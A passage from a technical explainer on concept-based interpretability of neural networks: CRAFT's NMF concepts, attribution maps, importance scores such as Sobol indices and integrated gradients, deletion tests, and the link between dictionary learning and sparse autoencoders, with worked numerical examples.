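v₁ = (10, 4, −2)/24 and v₂ = (−2, 4, 10)/24.

For the activation (2, 2, 2), the dot products with v₁ and v₂ are both 1, which is the correct code. Increasing channel 1 raises the coefficient of d₁ and slightly lowers that of d₂.

### Why the ordinary pseudo-inverse fails

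A simpler method uses the pseudo-inverse of the whole dictionary. When the atoms are linearly independent, this is the formula for V with all the atoms instead of only those in S. The pseudo-inverse gives the best reconstruction without the constraint z ≥ 0, so the result can include negative amounts of a concept.

For the activation (4, 1, 0), the pseudo-inverse gives coefficients of about 1.83 and −0.17. The correct non-negative code is (1.8, 0), so S contains only d₁. The correct derivative of d₁'s coefficient is d₁ divided by its squared length, which is (0.4, 0.2, 0), and the correct derivative of d₂'s coefficient is zero. The pseudo-inverse gives non-zero derivatives for d₂'s coefficient, so a heatmap based on it could mark evidence for a concept whose correct coefficient is zero.

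As channel 3 increases from zero, the code stays at (1.8, 0) until channel 3 passes 0.4. Then d₂ enters S and its coefficient starts to rise. The pseudo-inverse does not capture this threshold because it uses the same derivative on both sides.

Fel and colleagues use a more general technique called implicit differentiation. They write the conditions for a solution as equations with zero on one side. If a changes slightly, the solution must change so that the equations still hold, which gives a linear system for the derivatives. This avoids differentiating through every step of the algorithm that found z.

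To see that this gives the same result when D is fixed, let u = (zD − a)Dᵀ. At a solution, every entry of u is non-negative and every product zⱼuⱼ is zero. Differentiating this product gives

zⱼduⱼ + uⱼdzⱼ = 0.

If zⱼ is positive, uⱼ is zero, so duⱼ must be zero and the residual stays perpendicular to dⱼ. If uⱼ is positive, zⱼ is zero, so dzⱼ must be zero and the atom stays out of S. These two conditions give V again. If zⱼ and uⱼ are both zero, the atom is on the edge of S and there may be no single derivative.

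Fel and colleagues set up the equations for both factors of NMF. These equations require extra variables that the standard software they started from does not return, so they wrote a new solver. For a new image with a fixed dictionary, one can calculate u directly from z or use the formula for V.

### From a coefficient to a map of the image

The chain rule connects the coefficient to the pixels:

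change in zⱼ per pixel = (change in zⱼ per channel) × (change in each channel per pixel).

The first factor is vⱼ. The second comes from backpropagation, the standard procedure for calculating derivatives through a network. The software holds vⱼ fixed, forms the single number a · vⱼ and calculates its gradient with respect to the pixels. It repeats this for each concept, so 25 concepts require 25 backward passes. Each pass produces a concept attribution map, which marks the parts of the image that affected that concept's coefficient.

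Fel and colleagues draw the maps in their main examples with Grad-CAM, which weights each channel of a feature map by its average gradient and sums the channels at each position. If Grad-CAM uses the same layer as the factorization, every position has the same gradient, proportional to vⱼ, because a is an average over positions. The map's value at position i is then aᵢ · vⱼ times a constant, where aᵢ is the channel vector at that position. Finally, Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero.

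Before that last step, the average of the map is exactly the concept's coefficient:

average of (aᵢ · vⱼ) = (average of aᵢ) · vⱼ = a · vⱼ = zⱼ.

The map thus divides the coefficient among the positions. Suppose an image has only two positions, with activations (4, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 4). Their average is (2, 2, 2), and the code is (1, 1). The map for the first concept is 2 at the first position and 0 at the second. These values are reversed for the second concept, so the map separates and correctly locates the two concepts that pooling had mixed.

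If zⱼ is zero and stays at zero under small changes, the gradient is zero and the map is blank. This can hide a concept that occupies a small area, because the non-negative code of the average may leave it out. ICE codes each position separately, so it could still give the concept a positive coefficient where it appears. CRAFT's dictionary has one column per channel, so an analyst could also use it to code each position. At the last convolutional layer, this would often produce a map similar to the one from implicit differentiation, at the same coarse resolution. Implicit differentiation is more useful with methods that follow the gradient back to individual pixels.

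Heatmap methods that do not need gradients also work. For example, one can cover part of the image, recalculate the code and measure how much zⱼ falls. With either kind of method, the map shows which parts of the image contribute to the amount of a concept, not to the class score. A bright area could belong to a concept that hardly affects the decision, so CRAFT ranks concepts separately with Sobol indices, which measure how much the output varies when the concepts' coefficients change.

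### Why the astronaut became a shovel

CRAFT combines these steps to explain why a ResNet50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut "shovel". Because CRAFT uses concepts for the predicted class, it builds the dictionary from crops of images that the network labelled "shovel". It then encodes the astronaut photograph with this dictionary and ranks the concepts by their influence on the shovel score. "Dirt" and "ski pants" ranked highest, and the concept attribution maps located both in the photograph. Fel and colleagues conclude that the network recognized the astronaut's trousers as ski pants, probably because it had never seen a spacesuit in training.

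This explanation is more specific than a heatmap, but the dictionary limits what it can show. Non-negative least squares reconstructs the astronaut's activations using only concepts found in shovel images. Unless those images include spacesuits, the dictionary has no spacesuit atom, and ski pants may be the closest match available. The coefficient alone doesn't show whether ski pants were only the closest match or the network represents the two kinds of trousers in the same way.

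An analyst could check how much of the astronaut's activation the dictionary fails to rebuild, and whether the rebuilt activation still gives a high shovel score. If the score stays high, the shovel concepts are enough to reproduce the mistake. A more direct test would be to replace the trousers in the photograph with ordinary ones. If the network relies on the trousers, this should lower the shovel score more than a similar change elsewhere.

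Naming the concepts also requires interpretation. CRAFT removes one source of bias by not using the dataset's labels, but a person still has to look at a group of crops and decide that they show, for example, ski pants. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts are hard to define and that people may see what they expect in the crops.

Bianchi and colleagues explain another mistake in a similar way, using their own extraction method and a different technique for drawing the maps. VGG-16 had labelled a photograph of a volcano "traffic light". The most influential concept showed traffic lights hanging from cables, and its map marked electricity cables in the photograph. Another influential concept showed cars on a road and marked the bottom of the image. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that the training set may contain too few volcanoes in cities, which one could test by adding such pictures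 and retraining the network.

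## Estimating how much each concept matters to a decision

A factorization selects atoms that help rebuild the activations, but an atom can do that well without affecting the output. Suppose a class score is the dot product of the activation with the weights (1, −1, 2), and one atom is (3, 3, 0). The atom's dot product with the weights is zero, so adding any amount of it to the activation leaves the score unchanged. In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues give the example of a grass atom that helps describe a photograph of a Saint Bernard even if the network does not use grass to recognize the dog.

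*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures a similar gap in nine language models. It splits the contribution zⱼdⱼ of an atom into a part along the first principal component, the direction with the most variance, and a part perpendicular to it. The paper tests the 50 atoms for each model whose removal most damaged its predictions. Removing only the perpendicular parts did 71 to 107% as much total damage as removing the whole contributions. Removing only the parts along the first component did less than 7% as much in six models, though it reached 34% in one. The direction that matters most for reconstruction therefore often had little effect on the output.

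### Treating concepts as inputs

Heatmap methods treat the output as a function of the pixels and give each pixel a score. Fel and colleagues apply the same methods to the code. If z = (z₁, …, zₖ) is the code of one image, the output is

y = g(zD),

where g is the part of the network after the chosen layer and y is a single number, usually a class score. There are then only k coefficients to score, often 25, instead of about 150,000 pixel values.

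When only a linear layer follows, each concept's contribution to the score is its coefficient times its concept weight. If an image has the code (6, 1, 4), the concept weights are (0.5, 1, −0.5) and there is no bias, the contributions are 3, 1 and −2, and the score is their sum, 2.

The simplest importance score is the derivative of the output with respect to a coefficient,

∂y/∂zⱼ = the limit of [g(zD + εdⱼ) − g(zD)] / ε as ε goes to zero.

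The directional derivative measures how fast the output changes as the activation moves along atom j. Kim and colleagues introduced it, with a direction of length 1, in testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). In the example, the derivatives are the concept weights, so the second concept ranks first. But removing the first concept lowers the score from 2 to −1, while removing the second lowers it only to 1. The derivative doesn't account for how much of each concept the image contains. With NMF it also depends on the arbitrary scale of the atoms, since doubling an atom doubles the derivative.

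TCAV scores a concept for a whole class as the share of the class's images for which the derivative is positive. *α-TCAV* (2026) interprets values near 1, 0.5 and 0 as mostly positive, neutral and mostly negative influence. The score does not reflect the size of the effect. If the rest of the network is linear, the derivative is the same for every image, so any concept with a non-zero weight scores either 1 or 0, and the first two concepts in the example tie. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) instead takes a finite step along the concept and measures the change in the output, which captures non-linear effects that the derivative misses.

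Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the coefficient:

zⱼ · ∂y/∂zⱼ.

This gives 3, 1 and −2 in the example, and the arbitrary scale of the atoms cancels out. However, it uses the derivative at only one point. Suppose the output rises one for one with a coefficient until the coefficient reaches 1, then stays flat. At a coefficient of 3, the derivative is zero, although removing the concept would lower the output by 1.

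Integrated gradients solves this by averaging the derivative along a straight path from a baseline code to z. With a baseline of zero, the score is

zⱼ · ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂zⱼ at the code αz) dα.

In the flat example, the derivative is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest. Its average is 1/3, and multiplying by 3 gives the correct loss of 1. The scores of all the concepts add up to the difference between the output at z and the output at the baseline.

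Occlusion removes one concept and measures the loss directly:

g(zD) − g(z′D), where z′ is z with zⱼ set to zero.

RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) keeps concept j intact, shrinks the others by random amounts, and averages the output:

average of g((z ∘ m)D) with mⱼ = 1.

The mask m contains a random number between 0 and 1 for every other concept.

### Sobol indices and interactions

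CRAFT uses total Sobol indices to measure how much of the output's variation depends on each concept. Fel and colleagues chose these indices over derivatives because large networks have noisy gradients, and they argue that the noise grows with the distance between the chosen layer and the output.

1. Draw a mask of k independent random numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply each coefficient by its number in the mask, so that 0 removes the concept and 1 leaves it unchanged.
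3. Rebuild the activation as (z ∘ m)D and run the rest of the network on it to get an output Y.
4. Repeat this with many masks and compute the variance of Y.
5. For concept j, hold the other numbers in the mask fixed, vary only mⱼ and compute the variance of Y. Average this variance over many choices of the other numbers.
6. Divide the result of step 5 by the result of step 4.

In symbols, with m₋ⱼ for all the numbers in the mask except mⱼ, the index is

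Sⱼ = E[V(Y | m₋ⱼ)] / V(Y).

For step 5, the software uses a shortcut called the Jansen estimator. It takes pairs of masks that differ only in their jth number and estimates the variance as half the average squared difference between the two outputs in each pair.

A uniform random number between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12, so in the linear example a concept with contribution cⱼ adds cⱼ²/12 to the variance of Y. The squares of 3, 1 and −2 are 9, 1 and 4, which sum to 14.

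| Importance score | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| RISE | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Total Sobol index | 9/14 | 1/14 | 4/14 |

(The appendix of *A Holistic Approach* gives half these values for integrated gradients. That is a slip, but it does not affect the ranking.)

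The third concept has the second-highest Sobol index, although it lowers the score. Variance has no sign, so a high index means that the output is sensitive to a concept, not that the concept is evidence for the class. An analyst who reads a CRAFT ranking as a list of reasons for a prediction could mistake a concept that lowers the score for one that supports the prediction.

Sobol indices are more useful when concepts interact. Suppose either of two concepts is enough for a decision, with y = min(z₁ + z₂, 1) and both coefficients equal to 1. Removing either one alone leaves y at 1, so occlusion gives both a score of zero. The total Sobol index is 0.6 for each. Each concept accounts for 0.4 of the variance by itself, and their interaction accounts for the remaining 0.2. Both total indices include the full interaction, so they can add up to more than 1.

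Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the interaction equally, so each concept would get 0.5. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) restates a theorem by Owen that connects the two measures. ConceptSHAP, from the same paper by Yeh and colleagues as the completeness score, uses Shapley values to divide that score among the concepts. As *LIBERTy* (2026) explains, a concept's Shapley value is the average of what it adds to every subset of the other concepts. With 25 concepts there are about 33 million subsets to evaluate, so an exact calculation is rarely practical.

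### Deletion, insertion and correlation tests

The scores disagree even on a three-concept example, so researchers need a way to compare them. In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues adapt three tests from research on heatmaps.

Concept deletion removes concepts in order of importance by setting their coefficients to zero, and concept insertion restores them in order of importance, as in the FACE experiments. In those experiments, both tests measure the area under the curve of the network's output, so a smaller area is better for deletion and a larger one is better for insertion.

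The correlation test, called μFidelity, removes random sets of concepts, all of the same size. For each set, it adds up the importance scores of the removed concepts and measures the drop in the output. The μFidelity score is the correlation between these sums and the drops, and a perfect score is 1.

In the linear example, deleting the concepts in order of contribution gives outputs of 2, −1, −2 and 0. The area in the table is the average of these four values.

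| Scores used | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | −0.25 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| Derivatives | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.74 |
| Total Sobol indices | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.52 |

Sobol indices do worst on all three tests because they square each concept's contribution, which removes the sign of the one negative contribution. If every contribution were positive, squaring would not change the concepts' order, and Sobol indices would match the best deletion and insertion scores.

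In the *CRAFT* experiments, Sobol indices estimated concept importance better than TCAV did. Fel and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on 100,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet50, using five random seeds. Deleting concepts in order of their Sobol indices lowered the class score faster than deleting them in order of their TCAV scores, and inserting them in Sobol order raised it faster. The same was true for dictionaries from PCA and ICA.

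This is good evidence against ranking concepts by TCAV, but weaker evidence for Sobol indices in particular. TCAV doesn't account for how much of a concept is present, while the Sobol masks multiply the coefficients. Gradient times input also uses the coefficients and needs much less compute, so it would have been a more informative baseline.

In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues tested eight importance methods at four successive blocks of a ResNet50, averaging over ten ImageNet classes. On all three tests, the average result of the eight methods improved towards the end of the network. But the dictionary also changes from block to block, so some of the improvement could come from better concepts rather than better estimates of their importance.

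### Which scores are optimal at the last layer

Fel and colleagues also proved two theorems about the penultimate layer, where only a linear layer remains before the class scores. The first is that any method that ranks concepts in order of their contributions gives the best possible results for concept deletion and insertion. These methods include gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE.

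In a linear layer, removing a concept lowers the score by exactly that concept's contribution, whichever other concepts are missing. To lower the score the most, the best n concepts to remove are therefore the n with the largest contributions. The best set of n + 1 concepts is the same set plus the next largest, so a single ranking is optimal at every step. The proof uses matroids, structures from combinatorics for which a greedy choice at each step gives the best overall result.

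The second theorem is that the same four methods achieve a correlation of 1 on μFidelity. For the first three, the scores of the removed concepts add up to the drop in the output. The RISE score is half the contribution plus a constant. Since every removed set has the same size, the constants add the same amount to each sum and do not affect the correlation.

The theorems exclude the plain derivative, which ignores the coefficient, and Sobol indices, which ignore the sign. They do not show that the four optimal methods measure importance correctly in any wider sense. The methods and the tests both define removal as setting a coefficient to zero in the rebuilt activation, so any problem with that definition affects both.

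At earlier layers, the effect of removing a concept depends on which others are present, so there may be no optimal ranking. Suppose the output is min(z₁ + z₂, 1) + 0.4z₃ and all three coefficients are 1. The best single concept to remove is the third, which lowers the output by 0.4, while removing either of the others alone has no effect. But the best pair to remove is the first and second, which lowers the output by 1. Because the best pair excludes the best single concept, no ranking is optimal for both one and two removals.

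*ConSim* (2025) cites the theorems to justify using gradient times input. It defines a concept's importance for a class as the concept's highest score on any input that the network assigns to that class. This is simple, but one unusual input can determine the result.

*FaCT* changes the network so that each concept's contribution can be computed exactly at any layer. The network's layers have no bias terms, and each multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input. These matrices multiply into a single matrix, so the class score is exactly a sum with one term per concept. The researchers compared these contributions with derivatives and Sobol indices on 50 ImageNet classes, using eight images per class. Deleting concepts in the order of FaCT's contributions lowered the class scores and accuracy fastest, especially at earlier layers.

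The comparison put Sobol indices at a disadvantage. Because each dictionary had 8,192 or 16,384 atoms, the researchers used only four sets of masks per image, compared with 32 in CRAFT. Even four sets required more than 32,000 runs of the later layers for each image, while 32 sets with 25 concepts require fewer than 1,000. FaCT's contributions also do not give the exact effect of removing a concept, because removing it changes the matrices.

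### From single images to a class

Importance scores measure how much a concept matters to the network's decision, either on one image (local) or across a class (global). Global scores can be poor at explaining mistakes, because the concept that usually matters for a class may not be the one that misled the network. Attribution over the code gives local scores for every image, and Fel and colleagues build two class-level measures from them.

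The prevalence of a concept is the number of images for which it has the highest local importance. Its reliability is the network's accuracy on those images. A concept is prevalent but unreliable if the network often depends on it and is often wrong when it does.

A strategic cluster graph shows these patterns for a whole class. Fel and colleagues run NMF on the penultimate layer, use integrated gradients to score how important each concept is for each image, and use UMAP to reduce each image's scores to a point on a plane. The point's colour shows the image's most important concept. Images appear close together if the network classified them for similar reasons, even if their activations differ.

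The graph for "lemon" has four concepts: the texture of the peel, the shape of a lemon wedge, a pile of round yellow objects, and green objects hanging on a tree. Peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of the images. The pile of yellow objects was much less reliable, with an accuracy of 40%. The graph also helps explain errors. The network labelled an orange "lemon" because of its peel texture, and a cathedral roof because of its wedge shape.

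Both measures simplify the local scores. An image with importance scores of 3.0 and 2.9 for its top two concepts counts entirely towards the first, even though the network relied on both almost equally. The other three lemon concepts together account for only 10% of the images, so the 40% figure may be based on few examples. Low reliability does not show that a concept caused the errors, since photographs of piled fruit may be harder to classify.

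### Correlated and divided concepts

Sobol indices and RISE vary each concept independently, but real concepts often occur together. If wheels nearly always appear with a road, many masks create activations for wheels without a road, which the network may never have encountered. Concept vectors can also be entangled, as Nicolson and colleagues describe, so that the vector for one concept is associated with another. An importance score for "wheel" may then partly measure the effect of "road".

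Importance also depends on how the dictionary divides the activations. Suppose one concept contributes 4 to a class score and another contributes 3. If a larger dictionary splits the first into two atoms that contribute 2 each, the second concept ranks first. An analyst who recognizes that the two atoms belong together can add their contributions to recover the 4, but adding their Sobol indices does not recover the original index. Before the split, the two concepts have indices of 16/25 and 9/25, or 64% and 36%. After it, the two atoms have 4/17 each, or 47% together, and the other concept has 53%.

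### What to put in place of a removed concept

Deletion tests normally replace a coefficient with zero, but zero may not be a neutral value for the network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary and lists alternatives used in research on language models. Mean ablation uses the average value over reference inputs, resample ablation uses the value from another input, and optimal ablation uses the constant that least harms the model's predictions.

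Replacing coefficients with their averages instead of zero can reverse a ranking. In the linear example, suppose the average coefficients over the class are (5, 0, 4). Replacing each coefficient with its average lowers the score by 0.5 for the first concept, 1 for the second and 0 for the third. The second concept now matters most, because the image contains an unusual amount of it. Using zero measures how much of the score comes from the presence of a concept, while using the average measures how much comes from the difference between this image and a typical one.

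Setting a coefficient to zero removes the atom in NMF, but in centred PCA it sets the activation's component in that direction to the average. Deletion curves for the two methods therefore use different baselines and are not directly comparable.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the effects of changing single atoms in language models with predictions from a probe, a classifier that reads only the last token's activations. Of 548 cases in which setting an atom to zero had a non-negligible effect, 213 involved atoms that were never active at the last token, so the probe missed them. Mean ablation produced no such cases because it replaces an atom's activation with its average, which changes the activation even where the atom is inactive.

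FaCT found a few concepts at earlier layers that were active in every image, and deleting them caused a sudden drop in accuracy. The paper suggests that these concepts represent the average activation. If so, deleting them mainly pushes the activation far from anything the network normally processes, rather than removing a reason for the decision. Leaving these concepts in place eliminated the sudden drop, and FaCT's contributions still did better than the other scores.

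### When removal makes an activation unnatural

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that deletion tests are unreliable in general because a network can behave unpredictably on activations unlike any that real images produce. A large drop after a concept is deleted may therefore occur because the activation is unusual rather than because the concept is important. They cite work on heatmaps in which researchers hid a model's dependence on undesirable features by changing how it behaved on unnatural inputs.

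Removing pixels to test a heatmap can produce images unfamiliar to the network. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarizes several remedies researchers have tried. ROAR retrains the network after removing the supposedly important pixels, but the retrained network is not the one the analyst wanted to explain. ROAD fills in the missing pixels instead of retraining. The paper's own method regenerates the input without the concept and compares the effect with that of an equal number of random deletions. Tests on factorized activations could easily add this random control, which would show how much of a drop comes from deletion itself.

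Kumar and Ahuja's measure, SURF, does not use deletion. It predicts each class score by multiplying the amount of each concept by its importance and adding up the results, then compares these predictions with the network's output for all classes. One version of the error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted class probabilities and the network's, which is 0 for a perfect match and at most 1.

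They checked the measure on a ResNet50 trained to recognize 101 kinds of objects. An explanation built from the weights of the network's own last layer had an error of 0. Replacing the importance scores with random numbers, while keeping the same concept directions, raised the error to 0.862. The fidelity measure from ICE stayed perfect because it doesn't use the importance scores, so high fidelity is not evidence that a ranking of concepts is right.

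They then compared seven methods with five concepts per class. Sparse autoencoders had the lowest error, 0.195, followed by two methods that represent each concept as a subspace rather than a single direction, at 0.384 and 0.426. ICE had an error of 0.628 and CRAFT 0.878. Adding more concepts made little difference to ICE and CRAFT and sometimes made them worse.

These results do not show that CRAFT ranks concepts badly. SURF uses importance scores as weights to predict the output, but Sobol indices are shares of variance. In the linear example, multiplying the coefficients by the Sobol indices gives a score of about 5.1 instead of 2. The derivatives give exactly 2 but do worse than the contributions in a deletion test, so scores that predict the output correctly can still rank concepts poorly. Kumar and Ahuja also point out that ICE and CRAFT build each dictionary from images of a single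 class, so the dictionary reconstructs images of other classes poorly, while SURF counts errors on every class.

### Effects outside the dictionary

The usual importance scores describe g(zD), so they leave out the residual. At the last layer, the residual does not change the ranking of the concepts, even if it adds more to the class score than any concept does. Contributions are also still optimal on all three tests. Kumar and Ahuja make a related criticism of ICE and the two subspace methods, which account for the full class score only by including a residual that users cannot see or interpret.

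At earlier layers, the residual can change the importance of the concepts. Suppose a concept and the residual each supply one unit of evidence, and the output is the smaller of their sum and 1. In the rebuilt activation, removing the concept lowers the output from 1 to 0. In the original activation, removing it changes nothing, because the residual alone keeps the output at 1. An analyst can check for this by subtracting zⱼdⱼ from the original activation and comparing the effect with the one measured on ZD. *FaCT* avoids the problem by using the rebuilt activation as part of the network, so no residual reaches the output, but the explanation then applies to the modified network, not the original.

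## The shared dictionary learning problem and sparse autoencoders

An importance score takes the dictionary as given, so a poor dictionary leads to a poor explanation however good the score is. In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues treat the methods that produce dictionaries for image classifiers as versions of one problem:

minimize ‖A − ZD‖² over Z and D, subject to constraints on one or both.

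This problem is called dictionary learning, and researchers in neuroscience and signal processing studied it long before anyone applied it to trained networks. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also do dictionary learning. They are small networks that can find millions of candidate concepts in a language model.

### One objective, five sets of constraints

Each constraint amounts to an assumption about concepts.

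| Method | Constraint on the code Z | Constraint on the dictionary D | Assumption about concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | A single 1 in each row | None | Each input contains one concept, always in the same amount |
| PCA | Perpendicular columns | Perpendicular atoms of length 1 | Concepts have perpendicular directions, and a few of them account for most of the variation |
| NMF | No negative entries | No negative entries | Concepts add to activations and never subtract |
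| Sparse coding | Few non-zero entries in each row | Atoms of limited length | Many concepts exist, but each input contains only a few |
| SAE | Few non-zero entries in each row, which a trained encoder computes | Atoms of limited length | As for sparse coding, and a simple encoder can detect each concept |

PCA needs perpendicular columns in Z as well as perpendicular atoms, because rotating the atoms within the same subspace keeps them perpendicular and leaves the error unchanged. Fel and colleagues also give the columns of Z length 1, which is a slip in the notation because it would force every non-zero singular value of ZD to equal 1. They add that PCA can miss a concept that hardly varies. For example, if every picture of a dog shows the head about equally strongly, subtracting the mean activation removes the head from the data.

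An analyst can also combine constraints, for example by requiring the columns of NMF's non-negative code to be perpendicular. Two non-negative columns have a dot product of zero only if they are never positive in the same row, so each row can use only one atom. This resembles k-means, except that the atom's coefficient can vary from row to row. Fel and colleagues put the perpendicularity condition on the dictionary instead, where it would divide the channels, rather than the images, among the atoms.

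Papers place ICE differently in such a table. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) lists ICE as the method with perpendicular atoms, which makes it PCA. *A Holistic Approach* lists it under both PCA and NMF. Zhang and colleagues, who developed ICE, tested PCA, NMF and clustering and recommended NMF. A comparison that uses "ICE" to mean PCA therefore tests a variant they did not recommend.

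### Sparse coding

In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) used sparse coding to explain how the brain might represent images. They had earlier learned a dictionary for small patches of natural photographs, requiring each patch to use few atoms. The atoms resembled short edges, each with its own position, orientation and width. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to similar patterns.

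The 1997 paper also considers overcomplete dictionaries, which have more atoms than the input has dimensions. One of Olshausen's dictionaries has 200 atoms for 12 × 12 pixel patches, which have 144 dimensions. With that many atoms, a low reconstruction error means little by itself, because many different codes can rebuild the same patch exactly. Sparse coding therefore limits how many atoms each input can use, whereas PCA and NMF limit what the dictionary can fit by keeping k small.

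For a single activation a and a fixed dictionary, sparse coding solves

minimize ½‖a − zD‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₖ|).

The second term is the L1 penalty, weighted by λ. It pushes many coefficients to exactly zero and keeps the problem of finding the best code convex, so an algorithm cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Counting the non-zero coefficients would be a more direct penalty, but finding the best code would then require searching through combinations of atoms.

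Suppose a layer has two channels and the dictionary has three atoms of length 1: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals both 3d₁ + 4d₂ and 5d₃, and any weighted average of these two codes also rebuilds it. The coefficients add up to 7 in the first code and 5 in the second. The penalty is therefore lowest for the second code, which explains the activation with one concept instead of two.

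The penalty also shrinks the coefficients. With λ = 0.5, the best code is (0, 0, 4.5), which reconstructs the activation as (2.7, 3.6). Raising the coefficient of d₃ from 4.5 to 5 would reduce the error by less than it would increase the penalty.

The atoms need a limit on their length because the algorithm could otherwise double every atom and halve every coefficient, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. To learn the dictionary, the algorithm finds sparse codes for a batch of activations, adjusts D slightly to lower the error, rescales the atoms and repeats.

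### From repeated steps to an encoder

The best sparse code has no general formula, so algorithms approach it in steps. If the coefficients must also be non-negative, a standard step is

z ← ReLU(z + η[(a − zD)Dᵀ − λ]),

where η is the step size. The difference a − zD is the part of the activation that the current code fails to rebuild. Multiplying it by Dᵀ gives its dot product with every atom. A coefficient rises if the dot product exceeds λ and falls if it is smaller, while the ReLU stops it from going below zero.

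In the example with λ = 0.5 and η = 0.5, the first step from zero gives (1.25, 1.75, 2.25), so all three atoms are active. Later steps gradually move the weight to d₃. After 46 steps, the other two coefficients are zero and the third is close to 4.5. Variants such as FISTA converge faster by using information from previous steps.

At the first step, z is zero and the term zD vanishes, which leaves

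z = ReLU(η(aDᵀ − λ)).

This is an ordinary neural network layer. Its weights are ηDᵀ, its bias is −ηλ for every atom, and its non-linear function is a ReLU. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder of the same form,

z = ReLU(aW + b),

but it learns the weights W and the biases b instead of deriving them from D and λ. A linear decoder then rebuilds the activation as zD + c, where c is a learned constant vector.

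Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, train all these parts together. For each batch of activations, the encoder computes the codes, the decoder rebuilds the activations, and gradient descent changes W, b, D and c to lower the average of

‖a − (zD + c)‖² + λ(z₁‖d₁‖ + z₂‖d₂‖ + … + zₖ‖dₖ‖).

Multiplying each coefficient by the length of its atom keeps training from favoring long atoms and small coefficients. After training, the SAE codes a new activation with one matrix multiplication, an added bias and a ReLU. It learns the map from activations to codes once, whereas sparse coding solves a new problem for every input. Each step of the iterative method for sparse coding takes about as much computation as running the whole SAE, so 46 steps would take roughly 46 times as much.

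This saving made very large dictionaries practical. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million atoms on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. On average, fewer than 300 atoms were active per token, or less than one in 100,000 for the largest SAE. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

In a sample of ten million tokens, about 2% of the atoms in the smallest SAE were never active, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest SAE therefore had about 12 million working atoms out of 34 million. The encoder's ReLU helps explain why inactive atoms do not recover. If the input to an atom's ReLU is always negative, the atom's coefficient stays at zero under small changes to the weights, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent does not change the atom.

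### ReLU and TopK

A TopK encoder computes a value for every atom, keeps the s largest and sets the rest to zero. It needs no L1 penalty, so the remaining coefficients do not shrink. The user chooses the number of active atoms directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. However, a simple input gets as many atoms as a complicated one.

For the activation (3, 4), the dot products with the three atoms are 3, 4 and 5. With s = 1, an encoder that uses these dot products keeps only the 5 and returns the code (0, 0, 5), which rebuilds the activation exactly. With s = 2, it also keeps the 4 and rebuilds the activation as (3, 8), because d₂ and d₃ both account for the same part of channel 2. Training can reduce such errors by giving the encoder weights that differ from the atoms.

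Rocchi and colleagues also mention BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch so that some inputs can use more atoms than others, and JumpReLU, which sets values below a threshold to zero. These variants change how the encoder selects atoms, but the decoder is still linear, so the factorization A ≈ ZD has the same form (apart from the constant c).

### Superposition as the reason for a large dictionary

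Superposition is the usual reason for using sparse coding to look for more concepts than a neural network layer has dimensions. If a layer of p neurons represents more than p concepts along nearly perpendicular directions, one per concept, a dictionary with p or fewer atoms cannot include a separate atom for each concept.

Directions that are not perpendicular interfere with one another. For example, three concepts in a plane can have directions of length 1 at 120° to each other. If only one concept is present, in an amount of 1, the activation has a dot product of 1 with that concept's direction and −0.5 with the other two. A ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, so all three amounts are recovered correctly. If two concepts are present, each in an amount of 1, each is recovered as 0.5. If all three are present in equal amounts, their vectors cancel and the activation is zero, the same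 as when none is present.

Two dimensions can therefore hold three concepts, but only if the concepts rarely occur together. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) argues more generally that, without high sparsity, interference would cancel any benefit from superposition, so a network that uses superposition should have features that are rarely active. A method that looks for sparse codes might then recover these features.

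Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, a summary of research on a small language model, reports that an SAE split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. This does not prove that the network has that many concepts, because the researchers choose the number of atoms and an SAE could use several atoms for one concept.

Superposition also explains why SAEs don't require non-negative atoms. NMF could not use the three directions at 120° as atoms, because its atoms must all lie in the non-negative quadrant. Like semi-NMF, an SAE with a ReLU encoder requires a non-negative code but allows negative entries in the atoms. This matters for language models because researchers often study layers whose activations include negative numbers.

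### How far the image methods anticipated SAEs

The dates and acknowledgements suggest that SAEs have only a limited connection to the factorization of image classifiers and did not grow out of it, although the two share an objective.

In 2018, Olah et al. and then Collins et al. applied NMF to the activations of image classifiers. Their dictionaries had few atoms compared with the hundreds of channels in each layer. They found the codes by optimization, without an encoder.

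*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen, Olshausen and colleagues, March 2021) is the closest early relative of the language-model SAEs. It applied non-negative sparse coding to BERT, a language model with 12 layers. Earlier researchers had split fixed word vectors into sparse sums, so that "apple" became 0.16 "fruit", 0.22 "mobile&IT", 0.09 "dessert" and a few other parts. Yun and colleagues did the same for activations, which also depend on the words around a token.

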